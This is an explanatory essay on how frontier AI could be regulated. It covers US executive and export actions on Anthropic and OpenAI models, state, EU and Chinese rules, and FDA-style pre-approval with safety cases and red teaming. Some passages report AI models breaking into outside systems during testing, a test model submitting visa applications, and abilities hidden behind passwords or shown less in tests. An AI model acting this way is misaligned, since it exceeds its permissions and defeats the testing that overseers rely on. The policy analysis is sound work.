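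Their later paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), models learning from both wider use and the passage of time, since some side effects appear only after years. In this model, a speed limit, which caps how far the technology may spread or advance by each date and changes with new information, gives the best worst-case outcome. It is also the only policy with that outcome that regulators would still want to follow when the time came to enforce it.

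Both pairs of economists would restrict irreversible technology, but they differ mainly about how people learn of its dangers. If independent researchers can discover the dangers of AI while few people use it, a slow rollout sacrifices little and reveals a lot. If the dangers show up only in development and use, a slow rollout mostly postpones their discovery, and a trial with a firm upper limit is better. Neither model includes a way for an official to measure the "level" of an AI system, and Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say who should set the limit or how to enforce it.

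### Waiting while rivals go ahead

A company that waits voluntarily also risks losing its market to one that does not. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing to develop AI that surpasses human scientists. Each gains by arriving first, but a catastrophe caused by any of them would destroy what all three have. In the paper's illustration, the companies take 18 months to get through the most dangerous stage of development if they race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that limits all three, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%.

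Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so those probabilities are not forecasts. The comparison between one company slowing down and all of them doing so is more useful. If one company slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the safety benefit and that company falls behind. A rule that binds every company removes that disadvantage.

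In Gan's model, delay reduces risk when safety researchers use the extra time to make later systems safer. But if most of the danger comes from using existing systems rather than from building stronger ones, slower progress can prolong exposure to that danger.

### Whose costs people count

Officials are more likely to be blamed for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one. When an approved drug injures patients, journalists can interview the victims and politicians can demand resignations, but patients who die because a good drug was delayed usually never learn that it could have saved them. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that no congressional committee had ever investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings to criticise its approvals were too frequent to count.

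This pressure can change the decision even if an official is competent and honest. In the original example, review was better when h was above 11.7. An official who gives lost benefits only a quarter of their true weight will demand review whenever h is above about 2.9. Companies have the opposite bias. A company that enjoys the full benefit of its product but pays for only a fifth of the harm would choose review only when h is above about 59.

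Patients can correct the official's bias if they know what they are missing. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency later sped up access for people with life-threatening diseases. The activists could name their disease and the drugs they wanted. People who would benefit from a product that nobody has invented cannot organise in the same way.

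Established companies may want approval to be expensive. A test that costs $5 million takes 0.5% of a year's sales at a company that sells $1 billion, but half at one that sells $10 million. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally seek regulation and shape it to their own benefit. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that gave the FDA power over tobacco, a law its rivals called the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The law let many existing cigarettes stay on sale but required new products to qualify before they could be sold.

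Such support is a reason to examine who pays for the tests and which products are exempt. It is weak evidence against requiring approval, because a rule that protects a large company from competitors may also protect the public from a dangerous product.

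## Which default do today's AI laws and government orders set?

Most AI laws let a company release a new model without prior official approval. China is the main exception. American law permits release by default, but in June 2026 the US government kept two companies' leading models from the public, one by order and the other by request.

To classify the rules, suppose that a company finishes a powerful chatbot, sends each authority whatever the law requires, and hears nothing back.

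| Rules | What the company does before release | If officials stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | May offer the government early access | It may release |
| US export-control letter to one company, June 2026 | Applies for a licence to serve foreign users | Foreign users get no access |
| California and New York | Publishes safety information | It may release |
| EU, general-purpose models | Prepares documents and assesses risks | It may release |
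| EU, high-risk uses | Assesses the system, usually by itself | It may usually release |
| China, public chatbots | Tests the service and files with the internet regulator | It must wait |

### A voluntary review

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to regulate AI lightly. It wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own industries, with no single rule-making body, and to override state laws on how companies develop models (Gold, 2026, *The White House just laid out how it wants to regulate AI*). In April, Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, announced Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software.

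President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up a review of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The review works as follows:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage, uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
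2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building will be covered.
3. If so, it may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power grids.

The 30 days run before the partners get the model. The order sets no limit on the time between the partners' access and general release, so the public may wait longer.

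Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The developer could skip the review altogether, and if it took part, it could go ahead if the NSA had not finished its tests by day 30. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, officials define "covered" too narrowly, or the time is too short to find the risks. The test concerns only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not be covered.

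Section 3(c) was a smaller concession than it seemed. Just Security, a national-security law journal, points out that the President could not have created a licensing system without an existing law authorizing it or a new one from Congress. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls it odd that the order rules out "an FDA for AI" while creating what such an agency would need most, a government test of when a model has become dangerous.

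### One letter reverses the default

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to impose on Anthropic the kind of licensing requirement that section 3(c) had disclaimed. Its letter to the company required a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos or Fable 5, a related model that Anthropic had recently released, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone.

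According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, the letter came about because another American company told senior officials that researchers could get round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the danger. Anthropic says the letter gave no details, and that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, which rival models could also do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and outsiders can't judge who was right without the government's evidence. Either way, the company had spent weeks voluntarily testing Fable's safeguards with the US government before the launch, and this did not protect it from the directive.

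The letter cited two legal powers. One allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other allows the department to tell a particular exporter that it needs a licence because of the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain a product. Mayer Brown calls the use of these powers novel in several ways. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A bill before Congress would let the department control remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that the letter went beyond what the law allowed.

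On 26 June the department let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. On 30 June, while the lawsuit was still pending, it withdrew the licence requirement for both models (letter quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable returned worldwide the next day.

In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick added that the department could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. He also wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests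 (Fortune, 2026). Another developer could not tell from this what its own model would have to do to pass.

For 18 days, the United States had a restrictive default for two models and a permissive one for all others, including Anthropic's older models. The change needed no vote. It also reversed the effect of government silence, because Anthropic could not offer the two models to foreign users until somebody granted a licence. British ministers acted as quickly at the start of the pandemic, but they had Parliament's authority, while the Commerce Department may not have had Congress's.

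The withdrawal did not restore Anthropic's original position, because Lutnick expressly kept the option of interfering again. The company therefore lacked even toleration in von Wright's sense. Some European lawmakers considered what this meant for their own countries and called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch".

### OpenAI waits for an answer

A request was apparently enough for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which received no such letter from the Commerce Department. OpenAI had planned to open its new GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after Anthropic's shutdown, but it released them only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told officials who they were. On 8 July the administration gave it the "green light" for a general launch, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has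 Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

No law obliged OpenAI to wait those 12 days, but it acted as though not having an answer meant no. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, quotes the company as saying it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

### A review framework that few people have read

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration had finished the voluntary framework in early August. The administration did not publish it, and on 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the President to release it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The framework was still secret on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

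Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from leaks. *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet The Blaze, repeats details that three unnamed people gave Axios. Officials reportedly use secure computer systems to examine closed models, whose developers don't release the underlying files. During the 30 days, the developer's staff can make only limited use of the new model. Open-source models are exempt.

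If that is right, the exemption covers the releases that are hardest to undo. Anthropic could switch Fable off in an evening, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A government worried about irreversible harm would have more reason to look at open models first, unless it thought they were too weak to matter.

Keeping the framework secret also favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the big developers have read it, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A newcomer with a strong closed model can ask the government whether the model is covered, but can't look up the answer or plan around it years ahead. Even under a restrictive drug law, companies can find out from the law which trials they need to run.

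### Is it licensing?

Critics on the left and the right say that the United States now in effect licenses frontier models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration sets the standard a model must meet and decides who gets early access and when the public can use it. Adam Conner wrote both that article and the October one on the framework's secrecy, so the two represent one critic's view. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank FAI, reached the same conclusion in June, and its author had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order.

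The administration's formal answer is section 3(c), which states that the order does not require anyone to seek approval. This describes the order correctly, because a company that releases a model without review breaks none of its rules. The government would need another law to punish the company, but critics reply that it found one within ten days.

The phrase "de facto licensing" fits what happened to Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6 in June and July. It describes American AI in general less well, since there is no sign that the maker of an ordinary chatbot has to wait for government approval. The Center for American Progress also goes too far when it says that the administration is punishing companies for not complying with its requests, because Anthropic had cooperated before the launch and the reported reason for the letter was a flaw in the safeguards.

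The government may have more freedom under this arrangement than a licensing law would give it. Officials who run a licensing scheme normally have to publish their criteria, give reasons for a refusal and defend it in court. OpenAI had none of these protections in June, because the government had not officially refused it anything. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy", in which officials intervene case by case without spelling out the rules.

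This discretion worries people most, again on both sides. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it fears that a president could secretly demand control over what a model says, or give one party early access before an election and deny it to the other. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, argues that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract whatever concessions it likes. There is no evidence that the administration has done either of the things the Center fears. But if it did, the companies would have good reason to keep quiet, and the public has no document to check the decisions against.

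### Promises and deadlines

After these interventions, the White House turned to promises. On 29 September Trump and the heads or founders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. Each company promised four layers of control, which Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes:

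- technical controls that monitor what a model can do and stop it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord is not a law and does not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It requires no official approval. If an auditor found a serious fault, the company would still decide whether to hold back the model. However, the signatories accepted that the measures could later become law.

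In October a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report and fix misbehaviour by their models at once. A model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the instruction as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The task force's leaders warned that late reports and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated", but did not propose a rule that would make either an offence. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It ordered a report on AI risks and did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

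Officials met the accord's signatories again on 3 December and agreed on deadlines (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor, and to announce how it will monitor its models. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. The companies only "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January. The deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has kept its commitments, but the White House did not mention a penalty for missing them in its statement.

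### States require disclosure

American states have gone further than Congress, though not as far as requiring approval. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model no later than its release. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

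New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has enacted safeguards too. These laws require a company to explain what it is doing, and the state can fine it for failing to do so or for breaking its own published plan. But no state official has to read the report before the model goes on sale, so a company with a badly designed safety plan could still release its model on time if it described the plan honestly. Disclosure does improve control after release, because investigators and injured people can compare what a company promised with what it did.

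### A judge instead of a letter

President Trump signed an order in December 2025 meant to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules, but properly overriding state law takes an act of Congress. Several federal bills are in circulation. One introduced in 2025 would require evaluations of certain AI systems before use. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency and security testing.

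The proposal that bears most directly on the June case is a draft bill that Politico obtained and attributed to Anthropic. Business Today summarises it. Before the government could block a model, it would need to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that the model would kill or severely injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. The procedure has several steps:

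1. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically assess the frontier developers and their models.
2. If an evaluator finds an imminent danger of this kind, the department must receive the findings within 72 hours.
3. If the department agrees, it asks a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.
4. The model stays available unless the judge orders otherwise.

Under the draft, no other federal agency could halt a model by itself, which would have ruled out the letter of 12 June. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports with federal ones.

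This design is strongly permissive. If the evaluator misses the danger, the department hesitates or the judge is not persuaded, the model stays available to the public. Someone has to prove the danger to a high standard, against a company that has excellent lawyers and knows its own system best. No AI incident reported by the time of the draft had done damage on anything like the scale the draft requires, so the power might go unused until the first catastrophe was close. The companies being assessed would also pay the evaluators, although the fee could not depend on the result.

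Anthropic stands to gain from such a law because it received the only letter so far, but that doesn't make judicial review a bad idea. A judge would have required the Commerce Department to show its evidence against Fable, and in an emergency judges can rule within hours. When Anthropic lost access to its models in June, it said that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. The Center for American Progress wants something similar but easier for the government to use. The executive could temporarily restrict a model on its own authority, but it would then have to disclose the decision and defend it in court, and Congress could overrule it. This plan would keep a dangerous model unavailable while judges deliberated, whereas the draft bill would leave it in use.

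### Europe combines several defaults

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets different defaults for different kinds of AI. It permits by default any system that falls into none of its categories. A program that sorts holiday photographs, for example, may go on sale without an assessment.

The Act bans a short list of practices. These include scoring people by their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and building face-recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet. The bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

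High-risk AI systems need an assessment before sale. They include software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. For most of the listed uses, the company assesses its own system, signs a declaration and enters the system in a public register. It may then sell without waiting for official approval. Only some systems, such as certain kinds of biometric identification and AI in many medical devices, need a certificate from an independent body before sale.

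The Act's high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until December 2027, a company can put a new hiring program on the European market without the assessment the Act will require. Programs already on sale when the duties begin will mostly be grandfathered, meaning they are exempt until their makers change the design significantly.

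Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025. Developers must keep technical documents, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to carry "systemic risk". Its developer must tell the European Commission about the model within two weeks, test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These rules do not require developers to get the Commission's consent before releasing a model.

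Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If Fable's safeguards had failed in Europe, the Commission could have made its developer withdraw it. The Commerce Department did the same in effect, but the Commission would have been acting under a published law and subject to the European courts.

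### China makes public services wait

China comes closest to forbidding by default. Rules in force since August 2023 cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, this applies to almost any public chatbot. Companies that build models for research or use them only internally don't have to file.

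The company first tests its own model. It then applies through the regulator's provincial office, and officials may try the service before the national regulator adds it to a published list. The rules set no deadline after which an unanswered application counts as approved. Baidu, a Chinese search company, showed its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August, when the regulator cleared the first services for launch. By the end of 2024 the regulator had listed 302 services. An app built on a listed model needs only a simpler local registration, so the wait mainly affects companies with new models.

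China's process is officially a filing requirement, but it works like licensing because a company cannot launch until the regulator accepts its filing. The James Madison Institute, which argues against reviews in the United States, claims that China turned a registration process into a licensing regime and warns that Washington could do the same. The Chinese regulator also uses the process to control political speech, so the number of approvals is a poor guide to how safe the models are in other respects.

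Chinese developers can read the test for their models, whereas the American test for frontier models is voluntary and classified. The Chinese standard, first issued in 2024, lists 31 kinds of risk for developers to check, including content that threatens the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should.

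## Could frontier AI models be approved before use, as medicines are?

Before President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, his economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was considering an order that would make companies prove advanced AI models safe before release, and compared this to the FDA's review of medicines. Castro reports the remark and argues against the idea in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. The order Trump signed made the review voluntary. Proposals for compulsory approval go back to at least 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that his company supported licensing requirements like those in other high-risk industries.

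Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a regime in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Many rules have only one of these parts. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for instance, required developers to report some test results but gave officials no veto.

Drug companies run trials the way the FDA wants because they cannot sell a drug without its approval. They also have a reason to keep the agency's trust, since much of their profit will come from drugs it has not yet approved. AI developers similarly depend on their next model, so they could have the same reason to keep a regulator's trust.

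*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes an approval process for AI adapted from the FAA's procedure for new aircraft. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses licences as one of several ways to enforce safety standards, and would use them only for the highest-risk AI.

| | American medicines | Salvador | Anderljung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | A drug, for stated uses | A model, for stated conditions of use | An activity, such as releasing a model, or the company itself |
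| When | Before human trials and before sale | Before training and before release | Before wide release, and possibly before development |
| Evidence | Laboratory work, animal studies and clinical trials | Forecasts and security checks, then tests agreed for that model | Compliance with safety standards, including risk assessments and outside testing |
| Who can stop it | The FDA | A new federal agency, through a board for each large project | A licensing authority |

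### A model, a version, a use or a company?

A drug is fairly easy to approve because its molecule stays the same and regulators can combine the experiences of thousands of patients who take it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that AI models are much less stable. A developer or customer can change how a model behaves by fine-tuning it (training it further). They can also connect an unchanged model to software that lets it do more. Test results for one version may not hold for another, and the law would have to settle how much change makes a model new.

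Salvador's scheme would require approval for the model itself, not for the products that other companies build on it. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the figure California also uses, and officials could add smaller models with unusual features. Each approved model would get a "deployment card" listing the conditions under which the developer may offer it, so a model cleared for a company's own staff would not automatically be cleared for the public. A developer who fine-tuned an approved model to fix a safety problem would have to tell the agency, but could normally keep the model in service during any new tests. This is looser than the rule for medical devices, whose makers need a new application for a significant change unless the FDA has already approved a plan for it.

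The amount of calculation is easy to measure but becomes a worse guide to danger as methods improve. The best language model of 2021, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). By late 2023 a model with 7 billion, one-fortieth as many, scored higher on a widely used test of knowledge. A fixed threshold would exempt increasingly capable models. If the agency lowered the threshold to catch them, it would have many more applications to review. Salvador counts this among the most serious problems with the scheme.

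Licensing the company instead of each model would avoid a separate decision on every version, much as a bank doesn't need permission for each loan. But the authority would know less about any particular model. Some of the risk is also outside the developer's control. Another company might turn a general model into a tool for running laboratory equipment and create most of the risk itself, yet lack the expertise and inside information to test the model properly.

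### Before training or before release?

A company can shelve a drug that fails its trials, and the drug is then unlikely to hurt anyone. An unreleased AI model is more dangerous to keep, because a thief can copy it and the developer's own staff may already be using it. In 2026, models from more than one developer got into outside organisations' computer systems during testing. An authority that first examined a model just before its release could not have prevented this.

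Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may also need a licence to build the most dangerous models. The licence could require them to protect the model from theft and to assess the risks before training starts. American law already requires permission in advance for some other kinds of research. An experimental aircraft needs a certificate before it can fly, and most laboratories must register with the government before they handle certain dangerous microbes and toxins.

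Salvador divides the process into five phases:

1. The developer plans a model and tells the agency how much calculation it will use. Most projects fall below the threshold and need nothing further.
2. Before training, the developer describes the model, forecasts how well it will perform at several points during training, and shows that its data centres are secure. The agency checks all this before it authorises training.
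3. During training, the developer tests the unfinished model and compares the results with its forecasts. Meanwhile, the agency and the developer agree on what the finished model must satisfy and which tests will show that it does.
4. After training, the developer runs the tests. Officials get full access to the model, repeat a sample of the experiments and decide whether to allow release.
5. After release, the developer reports incidents and tests the model again from time to time. The agency can suspend or revoke its approval.

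The forecasts in the second phase give the agency a reason to act before training ends. If a model already matched the best in the world a third of the way through training, and was still improving quickly, the board could halt the run. Developers would have reason to forecast honestly, because overestimating would mean paying for unnecessary security and underestimating would risk a pause. However, methods for predicting a model's overall performance do not reliably predict abilities that appear suddenly.

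Rules on training would be easier to enforce than rules on use. A training run above the threshold needs a huge data centre and a lot of money, so it is hard to hide. A developer could much more easily let its engineers secretly use a copy of a finished model, or submit one model for approval and release another. Volkswagen similarly fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Researchers have shown that a model's abilities can likewise stay hidden until someone types a password. Volkswagen's scheme came to light when an employee told regulators, and Salvador wants legal protection for AI workers who do the same.

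### What would count as proof?

Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of good evidence may be the greatest obstacle to approving AI. Drug reviewers know that many medicines damage the liver, and they can use a large trial to measure how often a new one does. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a general-purpose model, or estimate the probability of many of the dangers already identified.

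Much of the testing is red teaming, in which experts try to make a model do something harmful. They tend to miss problems they didn't think to look for. Financial regulators had the same difficulty before the 2008 crisis, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

A model that passes every safety test may still fail in use. Suppose testers make 10,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. If its true failure rate were 3 in 10,000, the chance of this result would be 0.9997<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, so the model might still comply with up to 300 of every million such requests. This estimate assumes that users ask in the same ways as the testers, but people who want to misuse a model will search for ways the testers missed.

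Tests also become less reliable as models improve. METR, a research group, estimates the longest tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In May 2026 it said that its current set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, and it could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. Even developers, who have full access to their own models, have trouble ruling out danger. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest danger level in its own classification of hacking ability.

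Current tests give officials better grounds for refusing a model than for approving one. If a model designs a working pathogen in a test, officials have a strong reason to block it. If it doesn't, the model may lack the ability, but the testers may also have prompted it poorly, or it may behave more safely in tests than in use. The last two possibilities matter much more for a model that can do the work of a research scientist than for a chatbot that struggles with school biology.

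Approval can come with conditions. If testers find no severe danger but remain unsure, Anderljung and colleagues suggest limiting who may receive the model and monitoring it closely for a period, such as 12 months. If they find both severe dangers and safe uses, the developer could check customers' identities and restrict how they use the model. Only a model with severe dangers that no safeguard reliably controls would have to be withheld. Anderljung and colleagues would also count an ability as dangerous only if it made harm significantly more likely, so repeating instructions from a library book would not count.

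The authority would still need a standard for these decisions. American aviation rules are exact, requiring, for example, that an airliner's emergency lights work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. No comparable list exists for AI, and a list of exact tests could leave out the danger that mattered. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make models safe and secure, and adding exact rules as knowledge improves. Until then, regulators would closely watch how developers applied the principles.

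That is sensible for rules that companies must follow, but it is riskier when officials can block a product. An official who can refuse any model that is not "safe and secure" has almost as much discretion as the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators know too little to write detailed rules, yet can judge whether a company's precautions are good enough. This may be true, since it is often easier to find faults in a plan than to write one, but judging those precautions would take many more experts than governments now employ.

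### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The developer writes it, and someone else checks it for mistakes. Engineers already use safety cases for submarines, railways and air traffic control. In one standard notation, they draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims beneath it and the evidence at the bottom.

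For a public chatbot, the main claim might be that it will not help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer could support this with three smaller claims:

- The chatbot refuses dangerous questions, as shown by red teaming.
- A separate program catches dangerous answers that get through, as shown by tests of that program.
- Nobody can steal the model and remove these protections, as shown by an outside team's attempts to break in.

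This approach suits AI because it does not require a fixed list of tests. A developer with a new kind of safeguard can argue for it, and a reviewer can see which claim has the weakest support.

Suppose the chatbot wrongly answers one dangerous question in 100, and the monitoring program misses one dangerous answer in 100. If the two fail independently, one dangerous question in 10,000 gets a harmful answer. But a user who disguises a question as vaccine research may fool both. If every disguise that works on the chatbot also works on the monitoring program, the rate is still one in 100. Boeing made a similar mistake when it assumed that the cells in the 787 battery would fail independently. A safety case makes assumptions of independence easier to find, but reviewers still have to notice them.

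### Seven weeks and ten months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in 2026 how long each leading model had stayed at the top of its capabilities index. From February 2024 to June 2026, the median was about seven weeks, much less time than most government procedures take.

| Procedure | Length | Compared with seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Early access under Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days | About 0.6 times as long |
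| FDA's final review of a new drug | 6 to 10 months | About 4 to 6 times |
| FAA's certification of a new aircraft | 5 to 9 years | About 37 to 67 times |

Castro uses the aircraft figure to argue that approval would slow innovation badly. The figure overstates the delay from approval, because manufacturers apply early and do much of the design work while certification is under way. Boeing applied for approval of the 787 more than eight years before the aircraft entered service, but for much of that time there was no finished aircraft to approve. The ten-month drug review is a better comparison, though the lead in frontier AI would still change several times during a review of that length.

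However, people keep using a model after it loses the lead, so the seven weeks mainly measure how long a developer can expect to sell the best product. If every developer had to wait ten months, each would keep its place in the order. Customers would get each improvement ten months later, though they could use the previous model in the meantime. But a developer that waited while its rivals did not would lose its lead entirely.

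Long reviews also create a backlog. If a company finishes a new model every two months and each decision takes ten months, it has five models under review at a time. By the time officials approve one, the company has four or five newer ones, some of which may be safer.

Salvador proposes saving time by planning the tests during training and letting officials check results as they arrive. Salvador assumed that each developer would release a new generation every one to two years, an interval that now looks too long. In 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the general launch of GPT-5.6. An agency could keep up with this pace only by focusing on what had changed since the last approved model. It would then risk missing small changes that add up over successive models, as the FDA did with metal hips.

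### Rivals, foreign models and free speech

A licence, like any compulsory test, costs a small company proportionately more than a large one. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen established companies, and suggest that governments subsidise smaller ones. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which could easily afford a licence. Salvador thinks the burden on small companies is a fairly minor objection, since a company that can train a model above the threshold is already rich. That will be less true if the threshold has to fall. Carpenter and Ezell think approval probably works best in an industry with few companies, where a regulator can watch them all. This conflicts with the aim of helping smaller companies compete.

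Castro objects that American approval would not stop foreign developers, some of whom publish models for anyone to download. American companies would bear the cost of approval, while a determined criminal could use a foreign model instead. Carpenter and Ezell agree that common international rules would matter more for AI than for medicines, because harm from a model can easily spread across borders. They reply that strict rules sometimes spread across borders too. European drug regulation, for example, was once weaker than American regulation, but it tightened, and many observers now consider it the stricter of the two. That change took decades, which is too slow to help a country whose rivals in AI are only months behind.

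The objection is weaker for models that American companies themselves want to publish, because nobody can recall a model once it is published. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) therefore treats permission to publish a model as separate from permission to train it or offer it online.

Castro also compares AI models to publishing, which needs no advance government approval in the United States. Mark and Scher think constitutional protection of free speech probably covers the algorithms behind a model and text that people write with its help, but not its weights, the numbers that training produces. Even if it did cover the weights, they expect courts to accept an approval system with proper procedural safeguards, though the Supreme Court has not settled how far software counts as speech. They are more doubtful that courts would uphold a law classifying dangerous AI research as secret,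 because courts presume that direct bans on publication are unconstitutional. They also warn that Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could run an approval system, and that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

Castro also worries that officials who can block a model will use that power for political ends. This is a serious risk, but the letter to Anthropic shows that it exists even without an approval law, and a well-drafted law could reduce it.

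Castro instead proposes giving more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models with developers' cooperation, and fixing the insecure software that makes hacking easy. More secure software would help defend against attackers regardless of who built the model they use, so fixing it is worthwhile under any policy. Voluntary testing is a weaker safeguard than required approval, since a developer who dislikes the results can release the model anyway.

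### Starting with weaker rules

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approving AI before use. Drug approval took most of a century to develop. The American law of 1906 let officials remove bad medicines from sale but did not require approval first, and later laws depended on advances in statistics and clinical trial design. Before requiring approval for AI, governments could similarly learn what to measure from registration, compulsory reports and incident records.

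Regulators might also learn which tests can substitute for measuring harm directly. The FDA often approves a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. A test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack could serve the same purpose, but only once researchers know how well the result predicts real attacks.

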